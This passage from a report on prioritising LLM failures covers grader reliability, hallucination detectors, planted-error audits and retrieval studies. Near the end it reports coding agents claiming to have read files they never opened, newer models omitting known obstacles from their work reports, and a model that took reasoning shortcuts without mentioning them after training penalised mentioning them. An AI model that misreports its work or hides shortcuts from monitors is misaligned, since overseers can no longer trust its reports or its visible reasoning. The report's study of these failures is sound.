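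The grading models were also too harsh. In a check of 340 answers that they had given a 2.0, about a third deserved a 0 or a 0.5. In a separate sample of 100 answers, they flagged every answer that a person considered a substantial error, but only 18% of their flags were right. Models like these could help a team find severe errors for people to review, but a team that simply counted the flags would greatly overestimate how common such errors are.

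High agreement between people can also hide differences that matter. Wu and colleagues report that their physicians agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, where agreement means that the three ratings were within two points of each other. But a 7 means that leaving out the action would be a mild error, an 8 a moderate one and a 9 a severe one. If one physician chose 7, another 8 and the third 9, they would still count as agreeing, although the weights for those grades range from 1 to 24. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by calling an error severe only if all three physicians did.

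The most direct comparison of people and models, *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses much simpler errors. In it, 25 students and four models rated the quality of Chinese descriptions of pictures from 0 to 100. Each description had one mistake about a person's age or gender or the colour or type of their clothing.

The students considered gender mistakes the worst, followed by colour, age and type of clothing. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models put age ahead of colour. Only Doubao, a model from ByteDance, gave essentially the same order as the students, but it didn't separate the four kinds of mistake as clearly. In a similar experiment in 2020, colour mistakes ranked as the worst and age mistakes as the least serious.

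A wrong shirt colour harms nobody, so this study measures how bad a mistake seems rather than how much damage it does. It still shows a weakness in the common practice of checking model graders by their correlation with human scores. On text-only descriptions, DeepSeek-V3's scores had the highest correlation with the students' scores, at 0.78, even though it put two of the four mistakes in the wrong order. A developer who wants a model to help set priorities should therefore also check that it ranks the kinds of error as people do.

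NOHARM avoids much of this problem by having physicians decide in advance how severe each error would be, so that a model only has to check which recommended actions an answer contains. On that task, the model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. A developer could do the same by asking specialists to grade the severity of a list of possible errors once, then using a model to find those errors in thousands of answers.

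## Whether hidden errors can be measured and should rank higher

The detection rating (D) is meant to show how likely an error is to go unnoticed, but it doesn't specify who or what must notice it. An automatic check may flag the error before anyone reads the answer, or the user may spot it while reading. The developer may also learn of it from a complaint weeks later, which is too late to prevent that harm but can still protect other users.

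### What a single rating merges

The percentages in this table are made up. D uses the scale from the invented example, so it is ten times the share of errors that both the check and the user miss.

| Error in a health chat | Check flags it | User notices it | Developer learns of it | D |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Invented reference | 90% | 0% | At once, from the check | 1 |
| Garbled sentence | 0% | 90% | Rarely | 1 |
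| Wrong opening hours for a clinic | 0% | 10% | Within days, from complaints | 9 |
| Folk remedy | 0% | 10% | Possibly never | 9 |

Invented references and garbled sentences are both rated 1, but software catches the references and people catch the garbled sentences. If the developer has a program act on the chat's answers without a human reading them, garbled sentences rise to 10 and invented references stay at 1. Wrong opening hours and folk remedies are both rated 9, although the developer can correct the hours within a week and may never hear about the remedy.

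A team also can't always work out D from separate catch rates, so it is safer to test checks and users together. Suppose a check flags 80% of errors and users notice 50%. If the two catch errors independently, 10% of errors get past both. If users notice only errors the check has already flagged, 20% get past both. If users notice everything the check misses, none do.

### Looking up references and repeating the question

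The simplest automatic check searches a database for every reference in an answer. It catches an invented court case because no record of the case exists, but it misses a real case that the model has misrepresented and any false claim without a reference. It can also raise false alarms, as it did in the orthodontic audit when database requests failed.

Another check asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented this measure, called semantic entropy, in *Nature*, in 2024. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation. A language model groups the answers that imply one another, and the entropy is

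*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. If ten answers all mean the same thing, *H* is 0. If eight agree and the other two each differ, *H* is 0.64, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

Semantic entropy catches what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes as "arbitrary and incorrect generations". A model that invents a different court case each time would have high semantic entropy. Kim and colleagues use the word differently, to include errors that the model repeats word for word. A developer who buys a "confabulation detector" should ask which meaning the seller intends.

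Repeated errors are the main weakness of this check. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four models trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples were all wrong and meant the same thing. They tested several detectors on these errors and on errors that varied between samples.

Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each range covers the four models and both sets of questions.

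| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| A classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a second model's activity added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The collapse of semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition, because Tan and colleagues chose errors whose answers didn't vary. The drop in the other rows is more informative for a developer, because it shows that an error a model always repeats looks more like a correct answer inside the model, which the definition doesn't require. Reading a second model's activity helps because different models tend to repeat different errors.

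Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones. The models they tested are now old, but if the pattern still holds, sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

Sampling also misses some fabrications. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers from small Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a run, and there were nearly four times as many of these follow-on claims. A model might vary the name of an invented trial from sample to sample, then describe its results quite consistently. But Chakrabarti counts every claim that a web search failed to support as a fabrication, so the figures probably include recall errors.

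### Comparing an answer with its source

When a system answers from documents, software can check whether those documents support each sentence of the answer. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *CARE* for summaries of medical text. A model rated each sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the software flagged sentences whose average rating fell below a threshold. Across five sets of documents, it flagged 8–24% of sentences, including 83–95% of the hallucinated ones.

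Those labels came from GPT-5, and the checker was the smaller GPT-5-mini, so the two may miss the same errors. But the software also flagged 73 of 83 sentences (88%) that clinicians had marked as hallucinated. Judging from the published rates, though, only about a fifth to a half of its flags were correct, depending on the documents.

"Supported" here means supported by the document the system supplied. The maintenance assistant that retrieved a superseded procedure would pass this check if it summarised the old procedure faithfully. A developer would need a different check to catch that error, such as comparing the document's date or version number with a register of current procedures.

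Omissions are harder to flag than unsupported claims because the software has to identify what the summary should have included. Bedi and colleagues' system had to show reviewers between 26% and 72% of the sentences in the original documents to catch about 90% of omissions. At the upper end, this saves reviewers little reading.

### Are misconceptions harder to catch than fabrications?

The invented example assumes that 90% of misconceptions in the public health chat go uncaught, compared with 50% of fabrications. The way the checks work partly supports this assumption.

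| Check | Fabrication | Misconception echoing |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up references | Catches an invented reference | Misses a belief stated without a reference |
| Repeating the question | Catches an invention that varies | Misses a belief that the model always repeats |
| Comparing with a source | Catches a claim that isn't in the source | Catches it too, unless the source repeats the belief |

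Misconceptions are harder to catch by looking up references or repeating the question, but no harder to catch by comparing the answer with a reliable source. In the staff document assistant, checking every sentence, not just the citations, against the documents might catch most of the misconceptions that now get through. The public health chat has no documents, so its developer would first have to supply some, such as medical guidelines.

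Readers may also find misconceptions harder to spot because many readers already believe them. A user who has just told the model that a folk remedy works is unlikely to question an answer that agrees.

Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in training text may cause self-consistent errors, but they didn't test this. One of their results counts against it as the main explanation. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If most of these errors came from common misconceptions, two models trained on similar text should share more of them. The comparison isn't decisive, because the Llama model is much larger and general trivia questions may involve few common misconceptions.

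Misconceptions are also easier to test for than fabrications, because people can list them in advance. The TruthfulQA benchmark tests models on hundreds of known false beliefs, but a developer can't list every study that a model might invent. If the false belief comes from the user, software can remove the user's opinion from the prompt, ask the question again and flag the answer if it changes.

None of these studies compares how well the same check catches misconceptions and fabrications. A developer could run that comparison with little effort. With 50 errors of each kind, if the check caught 90% of one kind and 50% of the other, the gap would be far too large to attribute to chance. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to expect a popular misconception to be harder to catch than an invented reference, but not to expect every misconception to be harder to catch than every fabrication.

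### How often users notice errors

Surveys show that people know AI makes mistakes, but they can't show how many of those mistakes people catch. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they do so at least some of the time. People may overstate how often they check, and someone who checks an answer can still miss an error.

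In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants reported encountering hallucinations, 18% said they hadn't and 14% weren't sure. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". More than half of those who had encountered hallucinations said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content, so they would have little warning of a fluent, well-organised fabrication.

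People who report no hallucinations may have missed them. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found hallucinations in 251 of 800 answers from real conversations, or 31.4%. Current models may hallucinate less often, but at anything close to that rate, a regular user would soon encounter one.

Bedi and colleagues directly measured how often clinicians notice that a medical summary has left out important information. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews, highlighting the missing information they found. In the 38 reviews they did without help from software, they found 50.4% of the omissions and spent an average of 11.4 minutes per review.

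When clinicians could see the software's flags, they highlighted 60.3% of omissions, an increase that could be due to chance. Bedi and colleagues' main result is a larger increase, to 79.0%, but that figure also counts omissions that only the software flagged. The software flagged 56.7% of omissions, so the clinicians found about half of what it missed, much the same as their success rate without help. In this small study, the omissions that the software missed were no harder for people to find.

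A flag also doesn't guarantee a correction. The clinicians edited flagged and unflagged hallucinated sentences at similar rates, so a team that counts every flag as a catch will set D too low. The 50.4% may be too high for ordinary work, because these clinicians were told to look for omissions, which a busy doctor might not do.

Reviewers can do much better with other kinds of error. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. The share of misheard words a reviewer catches would therefore be a poor guide to the share of omissions they would catch.

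### What developers learn from complaints

Users who notice an error sometimes say so in the conversation, and developers can search for these remarks. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected negative feedback from real conversations. They used a model to judge whether each piece of feedback would apply to anyone asking the same question, and it classified 47.9% as doing so. Much of the rest was personal preference, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.

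Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked models to improve answers that users had criticised, with and without the users' feedback. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it, so users pointed out some errors that the model would not have found alone. When only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, a model acting as judge preferred that answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

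The researchers used another model to judge which answers had fixed the problem, but it agreed poorly with human reviewers on real conversations. Agreement was good on errors that the researchers had planted, and there the judge preferred the corrected answer 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. Even the results on planted errors are a reason not to let a model alone decide whether a repair has worked.

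### The case for and against ranking hidden errors higher

If two errors are equally common and equally harmful when missed, the one that is missed more often does more harm overall. A ranking by expected loss already accounts for this, so moving hidden errors further up the ranking would count their being missed twice.

Hidden errors may also last longer, which is a good reason to search for them. An error that does 100 units of harm a week will have done about 100 units if it is found after a week and 5,200 if it is found after a year. This is a weaker reason to fix a known hidden error before a visible one that does the same weekly harm, because from then on both do 100 units a week until they are fixed. The remaining difference is that the hidden error could return after a repair without anyone noticing.

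A high D can also be a reason to build a check instead of changing the model. In the public health chat, the training repair for misconception echoing takes four weeks and removes half of the loss, or 540 units per 10,000 answers. Suppose a new check took two weeks to build and caught half of the 120 misconceptions. Users would have missed 54 of those 60 errors, so the check would also save 540 units, at twice the return per week.

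False alarms would reduce that return. If the check also blocked 1% of the chat's 9,540 correct answers, at 2 units each, it would add about 190 units of loss and cut the net return to about 175 units a week. That is still more than the 135 from training, but now less than the 216 from the recall repair. Errors often get a high D because the obvious checks have already failed, so the check may also be hard to build.

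The detection rating, D, can even rise as a system becomes safer, so a team that watched only D could think the system had got worse. Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors that look for signs of uncertainty. The detectors missed 34% of the confident errors, meaning wrong answers that no rephrasing corrected, and 50% once the models were allowed to say "I don't know". But allowing that answer turned most of the confident errors into admissions of uncertainty, and their share of all wrong answers fell from 36% to 4%. The detectors therefore missed about 12 confident errors per 100 wrong answers before the change and 2 after it.

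The most serious problem is that hidden errors distort the occurrence rating (O). Suppose the chat's developer counts only the errors that someone catches. The next table uses the scales from the invented example.

| Kind of error | True errors per 10,000 | RPN from true rate | Errors caught | RPN from caught errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misconception echoing | 120 | 216 | 12 | 72 |
| Fabrication | 40 | 160 | 20 | 120 |
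| Recall error | 300 | 84 | 180 | 72 |

Misconception echoing falls from first place to a tie for last because its low count outweighs its high detection rating (D), which is still 9. The developer could correct the count by dividing it by the share caught, which gives 12 ÷ 0.1 = 120. But when the share is small, a small error in estimating it changes the result a lot. If users and checks catch 5% of misconceptions instead of 10%, the true number is 240.

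A repair can also reduce the number of recorded errors by making errors less visible. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from Google, in which a training run accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts in its written reasoning. According to the safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

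### Planting known errors

A developer can measure the uncaught share by putting known errors into answers and counting how many get through:

1. Collect correct answers and alter some of them. Include every kind of error on the list.
2. Have a specialist confirm that each altered answer is really wrong.
3. Mix the altered answers with unaltered ones and send them all through the usual checks.
4. Give whatever passes to typical users in a test, without telling them which answers are wrong.
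5. For each kind of error, divide the number that nobody caught by the number planted.

Telling users about the errors afterwards keeps them from leaving with a false belief. Even so, testing real patients on invented doses would be wrong, but volunteers or staff can be tested instead.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash plant four kinds of error: reversing cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, swapping one name or number for another, and reversing a logical condition. In one case the model changed an instruction to delete inactive user accounts into one that would delete every account.

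Their own check shows why step 2 matters. In a sample of answers to difficult questions, 92% of the altered answers were clearly wrong, but in creative writing only 59% were. If a reviewer passes 20 of 100 altered answers, and 8 of those 20 were not wrong, the real miss rate is 12 out of 92, or 13%, instead of 20%.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Without any feedback, the larger model in the same study fixed 86% of the planted errors but 70% of the problems that real users had complained about. The questions also differed, so this is only weak evidence. Reusing real errors from old logs would make the test more realistic.

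The number of planted errors limits how precisely the uncaught share can be estimated. If 20 out of 100 go uncaught, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. A hundred planted errors are therefore enough to distinguish a share of 20% from one of 50%, but not from one of 25%.

### Auditing a random sample

In an audit, specialists look for errors the system has actually made by reviewing a random sample of its answers, including those that no check flagged and no user questioned. They need to read fewer answers if they sample flagged and unflagged ones separately.

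Suppose a check flags 200 of 10,000 answers, and specialists confirm errors in 100 of them. They then read 500 of the 9,800 unflagged answers and find 5 errors, a rate of 1%. At that rate, the unflagged answers contain about 98 errors in total, so the check misses about 49% of all errors (98 ÷ 198).

With only 5 errors found, though, the true number of missed errors could be from about 32 to 227, or between 24% and 69% of all errors. If the team read 2,000 unflagged answers and found 20 errors, the range would narrow to about 37–60%. These figures cover only errors missed by the check. To estimate the share that users missed too, the team would also need to know which of those errors users noticed.

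Auditors miss errors too. If two auditors review the same answers independently, the overlap in what they find gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 are the same. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50, and together they found 46, so about four remain. This assumes that one auditor's misses are unrelated to the other's. If both believe the same misconception, they will both miss answers that repeat it, and the estimate will be too low.

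Some teams don't need to know the exact share, only that it is below a limit. Bedi and colleagues set their checker's threshold with labelled documents so that, on average, no more than 15% of summaries would contain an unflagged hallucination. With *n* labelled documents, of which a fraction *R* contain one, the threshold must satisfy

(*n* × *R* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.15

With 99 documents, at most 14 may contain an unflagged hallucination, because (14 + 1) ÷ 100 = 0.15. The added 1 allows for the chance that the next document also contains one. In tests on documents not used to set the threshold, 6–13% contained an unflagged hallucination.

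The guarantee depends on the labels being right and on new documents resembling the old ones. It limits the share of summaries that contain an unflagged error, not the share of errors that go unflagged, so a team can't convert it directly into a detection rating. Results became less reliable when Bedi and colleagues used a threshold on a different kind of document without resetting it.

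## Whether one ranking holds across deployments

A company may use one model in several products, such as a public chatbot, a document assistant for staff and a coding agent. It can rank the model's failures once for all the products, or each product team can make its own ranking.

The argument for a single ranking is that the products share a model. One round of training can reduce the same error in all of them, and the company only has to do the analysis once. Pooling the logs of every product also makes rare errors easier to find.

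The argument for separate rankings is that severity, occurrence and detection all depend on the deployment. A model may invent the same court case in two products, but only one may have software that looks up citations. A single ranking can also go out of date when the company changes models. Wang found that the worst subject areas differed between models.

Even if the teams agreed on one list of failure modes and rated each mode separately for every product, they would still disagree about which repair the company should pay for first.

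### Six conditions in RadSaFE-200

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, kept the questions the same and changed what the model could read. They gave 34 publicly released models 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology, a test they call RadSaFE-200, under six conditions:

- Closed-book: the model sees only the question and the possible answers.
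- Clean evidence: a radiologist adds a short explanation of why the right answer is right, typically about 32 words long.
- Conflict evidence: the radiologist adds one distracting sentence to that explanation.
- Standard retrieval: software searches Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, and passes on what it finds.
- Agentic retrieval: software searches and reasons in several steps, then writes a report on the evidence.
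- Maximum context: the model receives as many retrieved passages as it can take in.

Before the test, the radiologist marked the wrong answers that could plausibly lead to serious harm or delay if a doctor acted on them. A model makes a high-risk error when it chooses one of these. The error also counts as dangerous overconfidence if the model answers consistently when asked the question repeatedly, scoring at least 80 out of 100 for consistency. A contradiction is a wrong answer that conflicts with the radiologist's explanation.

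| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Contradictions | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Closed-book | 73.5% | 12.0% | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Conflict evidence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 11.7% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Maximum context | 74.0% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 6.0% |

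Clean evidence reduced high-risk errors in all 34 models. The improvement would be smaller in any real product, because the radiologist who wrote the evidence knew the right answer. Wind and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound.

The two kinds of retrieval are more realistic but helped much less. Agentic retrieval was more accurate than standard retrieval but produced slightly more high-risk errors. Its rate of dangerous overconfidence was no better than with no documents, rising in 18 models and falling in 14. All the models received the same report on each question, so a misleading report could have pushed many of them towards the same wrong answer.

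Agentic retrieval may also make errors harder to catch. In the closed-book condition, the average consistency score was 94.9 for correct answers and 87.8 for high-risk errors. With agentic retrieval, the scores were 96.8 and 93.0. This smaller gap would make a check that flags inconsistent answers less useful, so a team that added agentic retrieval would need to measure its detection rating again.

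Safety and accuracy diverged less than the paper's title suggests. High-risk errors made up 40% to 47% of wrong answers in every condition, so clean evidence reduced high-risk errors mostly by reducing wrong answers overall.

### How much of the variation comes from deployment

Wind and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the deployment more than on the model. In their analysis, the condition explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family explained 8%.

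These figures understate how much the choice of model matters, because they group models by family. A family such as Qwen or Llama includes small and large models, and the 34 models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Differences between models in the same family are part of the 43% of the variation that family, condition and their interaction do not explain.

Most of the 45% also comes from the two conditions in which the radiologist wrote the evidence. Among the other four, the average rate of high-risk errors ranged only from 9.6% to 12.0%, and the published averages imply that the condition would explain roughly 3–5% of the variation.

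The study therefore gives good evidence that accurate, relevant documents matter a great deal, but much weaker evidence that ordinary deployments differ from one another. It may also understate those differences, because it didn't vary the users, the questions or the checks.

It also can't show whether the order of repairs changes, because a model that picks from four or five options can't invent a reference or leave out a warning, and the labels describe how dangerous an error is, not its type. The closest result is that contradictions outnumbered high-risk errors with standard retrieval but not with agentic retrieval. However, the same answer can be both a contradiction and a high-risk error, so a developer couldn't treat them as separate repairs.

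The labels are uncertain too. A second radiologist agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels, so another labeller might have produced quite different rates.

One reason to use a shared list is that 15 of the 200 questions produced about 46% of all high-risk errors in the closed-book condition. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, and 33 of them chose a high-risk answer. Several questions still had a high-risk error rate above 60% when averaged over all six conditions. A company could put questions like these on one list and test every product on them.

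### One search system in three fields

Leung and colleagues' study of retrieval-augmented generation is better evidence about how failures rank, because they sorted errors by type. They used one model and one search system to answer 3,108 English questions about documents in finance, law and medicine. Their automatic classifier marked 832 answers as wrong and gave each a main error type. The table shows the three most common types, along with fabrication.

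| Error | Finance | Law | Medicine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The model misread a passage | 116 | 50 | 12 |
| The search missed a passage | 94 | 76 | 59 |
| A passage had lost its context | 19 | 71 | 117 |
| Fabrication | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| All errors, including other types | 353 | 274 | 205 |
| Share of questions answered wrongly | 22% | 35% | 27% |

A passage loses its context when software splits a document in the wrong place. In one example, a passage described how "the country" faces the part of the Pacific where most typhoons form. It didn't name the Philippines, so a search about typhoons there missed it.

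The most common error differs by field. A pooled ranking would put missed passages first (229 errors), followed by lost context (207) and misreadings (178). That order puts the right error first for law but not for finance or medicine. A team with a medical product would do better to start by changing how it splits documents.

The counts are rough because the classifier chose the same error type as a human only 40% of the time, and the same stage of the system 58% of the time. Random mistakes would tend to shrink the differences between fields, but the classifier might also make different mistakes on different kinds of document.

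The broader finding that most errors came from the search is better supported. Leung and colleagues checked 377 of the wrong answers by hand and traced 75% of them to a stage before the model wrote its answer. The classifier placed 68% of the same answers in that category.

Fabrication accounted for only 34 of the 832 errors, but users would probably have seen more fabrications than that. The classifier attributed an error to the model only when the model had received enough of the right text, so a fabrication that followed a failed search counted as a search failure.

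### Four kinds of deployment

The next table gives a starting point for four common kinds of deployment. Teams should replace it with their own measurements as soon as they have some.

| Deployment | Failure to examine first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Recall errors and misconception echoing | Many answers rely on the model's memory, and users may state false beliefs |
| Document assistant | Search errors | A good answer depends on finding the right passage |
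| Legal or scholarly drafting | Invented references | The text needs many references, and a false one can discredit it |
| Agent that acts without review | False or incomplete reports of its own work | The report may be all that a person reads |

The evidence is weakest for public chat. Calderon and colleagues' recall tests and the study of warm-sounding models don't show how often these errors occur in ordinary conversations. Models probably make recall errors more often than they affirm a user's false belief, since most questions don't contain one, but affirmed false beliefs may go uncaught more often. If the chat can search the web, search errors will replace some of its recall errors.

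For legal drafting, the main evidence is Charlotin's database of court decisions, which listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026. It can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI. It also includes only errors that someone noticed, so it probably understates how often filings misdescribe real cases, which is harder to spot than citing invented ones.

Untraceable references were also common in Allaf and Ozcan's orthodontic audit. A false citation can bring a fine in a legal brief but may only waste some of a reviewer's time in a draft article. In both settings, software that looks up every reference would catch most of the invented ones, and misdescribed sources could then become the first failure to fix.

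Claiming to have done work that wasn't done is a more serious failure in an agent than in a chat. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or text, then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had done. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some of its assigned files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. These figures imply that about half of all runs ended in a misleading report.

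Runs in which the agent skipped files and gave a misleading report missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which it opened every file. Part of the gap might arise because agents skip more files in harder reviews, but the skipping also contributes, since an agent can hardly find a defect in a file it never opens.

An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened is fabricating, but this failure needs its own entry on the agent's list of failures because it takes a different check. Looking up references won't catch it, but a program can by comparing the agent's report with the log of opened files. If nobody makes that comparison, the detection rating is high, meaning the failure is hard to detect, because a busy user reading the report has no reason to look further.

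The problem persists in newer models. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that its two November 2026 models performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a separate section, "Blocker Deception".

### Repairs to the model and repairs to one product

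A repair to the shared model, such as further training, affects every product that uses it. A local repair changes one product's instructions, documents, search software or checks. Staff who work on one kind of repair often have less time for the other, and each kind can change how useful the other is.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that adding instructions to Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced how often obstacles went unreported. Instructions are much quicker to change than a model, but a customer who builds a different agent on GPT-6.2 can't count on the same benefit and may have to write and test similar instructions. The failure should therefore stay on the shared list even if it becomes a lower priority for Codex.

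A local repair also has to address the right failure. NolanSmyth and colleagues found that giving parts of a task to additional agents, called subagents, increased the number of files covered but didn't fix the misleading reports.

Leung and colleagues tried two local repairs. They split documents at the ends of sentences instead of at a fixed length and passed more passages to the model. Wrong answers fell by 36%, with no change to the model.

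| Error | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| The search missed a passage | 229 | 122 |
| A passage had lost its context | 207 | 78 |
| The model misread a passage | 178 | 164 |
| Fabrication | 34 | 53 |
| All errors, including other types | 832 | 534 |

Misreadings moved from third place to first. The share of errors that occurred while the model was writing its answer rose from 33% to 54%, so the next repair is more likely to involve the model or its instructions. After a product team fixes its search system, its priorities may become more like those of the team that trains the model.

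Some of the increase in fabrications may come from labelling. Once the search finds the right passage, the classifier attributes any invention to the model, where previously it would have attributed it to the search. The model may also be fabricating more, since longer inputs give it more to get wrong. The team would have to read the 53 answers to find out.

Good documents can make the choice of model less important. In RadSaFE-200, average accuracy differed by up to about 18 percentage points between model families without documents, but by less than 7 with clean evidence. Some local repairs do little, though. Wind and colleagues had eight models answer each question repeatedly, usually 20 times, and took the most common answer. High-risk errors fell only from 9.4% to 9.1% without documents and from 7.4% to 6.9% with standard retrieval.

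A shared repair can also help one product and harm another. Training the model to decline to answer more often might suit a lawyer who needs real citations, but not people asking a public chat about dates and names. Wind and colleagues advise against recording a model upgrade as a safety improvement until someone has remeasured the errors on the site's own cases. The same advice applies to any shared repair, so even a company with one list needs to test each product separately.

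### Adding up losses across deployments

To decide which shared repair to make, a company can add up the expected loss from each failure across its products. This gives more weight to products with more users. Averaging the products' rankings or risk priority numbers would instead give a tool with a hundred users as much influence as a chat product with a million.

Suppose one company runs both products in the invented example. The public health chat gives 100,000 answers a week, and the staff document assistant gives 10,000. The company also runs a dosing tool for hospitals, which gives 500 answers a week. About once in 50,000 answers, the tool recommends a lethal dose that nobody catches, and the company counts each such error as 100,000 units of harm. The table shows the expected loss per week.

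| Failure | Public health chat | Staff document assistant | Dosing tool | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabrication | 20,000 | 100 | – | 20,100 |
| Misconception echoing | 10,800 | 270 | – | 11,070 |
| Search error | – | 4,800 | – | 4,800 |
| Recall error | 3,600 | – | – | 3,600 |
| Lethal dose | – | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Fabrication comes first because the chat is so widely used. If the chat and the staff assistant gave the same number of answers, search errors would come first. Fabrication overtakes them once the chat gives about 2.4 times as many answers as the assistant.

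The combined list is a poor guide for the staff assistant's own team. Fabrication causes only about 2% of the assistant's loss, and search errors cause most of the rest. If that team has its own engineers, they should fix the search while the model team works on fabrication.

The ranking can also change before the model team finishes. If the chat adopted the assistant's citation checks and they worked as well there, the total loss from fabrication would drop from 20,100 units to 4,100, below the losses from misconception echoing and search errors. So the company should estimate what a quick local fix would achieve before it commits six weeks to training.

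The lethal dose ranks last, although the dosing tool causes the most harm per answer of the three products. It averages 2 units, almost six times as much as the chat. The tool gives only 500 answers a week, so it would recommend a lethal dose that nobody catches about once every two years. The company would put that failure first only if it counted a lethal dose as more than 2 million units of harm instead of 100,000.

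Ranking by the sum is reasonable if the company can make only one repair and has counted every harm properly, because the chat does far more harm in total. But it also makes the dosing tool's place on the list depend on how many people use the chat. If that number doubled, the lethal dose would fall further behind the chat's failures, even though the tool's patients would be in as much danger as before.

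The company can solve part of the problem by considering how long each repair takes. Suppose a check on maximum doses takes half a week to build and blocks 90% of the lethal doses. It removes 900 units a week, a return of 1,800 units per week of work. If the repairs described earlier for the chat worked equally well in the staff assistant, the return would be about 1,000 for fabrication, 1,400 for misconception echoing and 2,200 for recall errors. The lethal dose would move up to second of the four.

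A company shouldn't rely on a severe failure being easy to fix, though. It can apply the firm limit on lethal errors suggested earlier to each deployment separately, for example by allowing at most one uncaught lethal dose per million answers. The dosing tool's rate is twenty times that limit, so the company would have to repair or withdraw the tool, wherever the failure ranks on the combined list.

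Error rates are also hardest to measure in small deployments. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-50,000 error even once, the dosing tool's team would need about 150,000 answers, or almost six years of use. The team would instead have to run the tool on many test cases, or start from the rate in a larger product that uses the same model and adjust it for the hospital's own checks.
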